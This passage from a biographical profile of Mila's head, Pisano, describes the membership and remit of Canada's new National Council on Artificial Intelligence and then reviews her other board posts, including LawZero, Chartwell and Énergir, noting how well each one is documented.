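- **Research:** Yoshua Bengio; Sanja Fidler, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead an Nvidia laboratory; Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University; and Pisano, as head of Mila.
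- **Investment and banking:** Ajay Agrawal of Intrepid Growth Partners; Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures; John Graham, head of CPP Investments; and Louis Vachon, former head of the National Bank of Canada.
- **Other business:** Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare, and Eric Lamarre, an adviser at McKinsey, where Pisano once worked.
- **Government:** Senator Thomas Pitfield, formerly Carney's principal secretary; Jody Thomas, a former national security adviser; and Patrick Pichette, head of the federal Digital Transformation Agency, who is a member by virtue of his office.

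Pisano is the only person on the list who currently heads a national AI institute. Like several other members, she knows the field mainly from running or financing organisations in it.

The Council advises on how AI for All should develop, including how to get more organisations to use AI, build up large Canadian companies and create computing infrastructure under Canadian control. Members will also advise on making AI safer and protecting democracy. They cannot decide policy, which remains the responsibility of ministers and their departments. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and cabinet, helps them.

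Carney plans to help set the Council's agenda, especially where the responsibilities of several departments overlap, according to the Canadian Press report carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory council* (2026). The government describes the Council's advice as independent, and members may well be free to answer as they like, though the Prime Minister will help choose the questions.

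The Council is separate from the AI Strategy Task Force, which the government set up in September 2025. The Task Force had 28 members and the temporary job of recommending what the new strategy should contain. It finished after the strategy came out in June 2026. The Council began four months later and advises on carrying out and revising that strategy. Riehl named Agrawal and Pichette, but not Pisano, as Council members who had also served on the Task Force.

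Two older groups continue alongside the Council, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence dates from 2019 and deals with Canada's strengths in AI, economic growth and Canadian values. After opening its AI safety institute in November 2024, the government created the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which advises on risks.

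The new Council's membership soon drew criticism. In AI by All's open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, campaigners asked for permanent representation for civil society, Indigenous Peoples and equity-seeking communities. They addressed the letter to Carney, two ministers and the Council's members, including Pisano. Their complaint about civil society has some basis, since Riehl and the Canadian Press identified no member as coming from a union or an advocacy group.

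### Her other posts

Pisano's outside posts differ a good deal in subject, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

| Organisation | Since | Field | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Council on Artificial Intelligence | October 2026 | AI policy, including safety | Current |
| LawZero | Unknown | AI safety | Current |
| Chartwell | May 2022 | Seniors' housing | Current |
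| Énergir | Unknown | Gas distribution | Current |
| Montréal International | Unknown | Regional economic development | Probably current |
| Human Technology Foundation | Unknown | Ethics of technology | Unclear |
| Canada's Top 40 Under 40 | Unknown | Business awards | Unclear |

LawZero is the only organisation on this list that does AI safety research. Bengio announced it in June 2025, so her seat is probably fairly recent. LawZero introduces her by citing her experience in leadership, strategy and transformation, which suggests it wanted help running the organisation more than scientific advice.

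Pisano's best documented outside post is her seat on the board of Chartwell, which operates more than 150 residences for older people. She is a director of Chartwell Master Care Corporation, whose board oversees the business, and a trustee of CSH Trust, another part of the group. Chartwell's investors vote on both positions, and the company reports that in 2025 she received 97.6 per cent of the votes as a director and 99.3 per cent as a trustee. Chartwell classes her as independent of its management.

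That year she attended every meeting she was due at and served on two committees, one for investment and one for compensation, governance and nominating. If a director fails to win a majority of votes, they must offer to resign, and the second committee recommends whether the trustees should accept. Pisano's term was due to end on 18 June 2026 unless investors re-elected her. They evidently did, because Mila still listed the directorship that autumn.

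Énergir's board supervises management and guides the company's main strategic decisions. Three of Pisano's fellow directors manage infrastructure investments at La Caisse, and others have long careers in energy or heavy industry. Her entry on Énergir's website is mostly about recruiting executives and managing change, so she probably contributes more on those subjects than on gas.

Chartwell's April 2026 circular to investors also listed current posts at Montréal International, which attracts foreign companies and workers to the city, and at the Human Technology Foundation. Mila's later biography mentions neither. She may have left both posts during the summer, or Mila may have listed only the posts it considered most important.

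A second source, Énergir, lists her as a current board member of Montréal International. Énergir has updated other directors' entries in 2026, but hers leaves out LawZero and the National Council, so it may be older. She was probably still on Montréal International's board in the spring, and nothing indicates that she has resigned. Chartwell's circular is the only source for her post at the Human Technology Foundation.

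Canada's Top 40 Under 40 lists Pisano on its advisory board, but the page has no date. Neither Mila nor Énergir mentions a current post at Forum IA Québec, an organisation created to bring the province's AI sector together, so any role she had there has probably ended.
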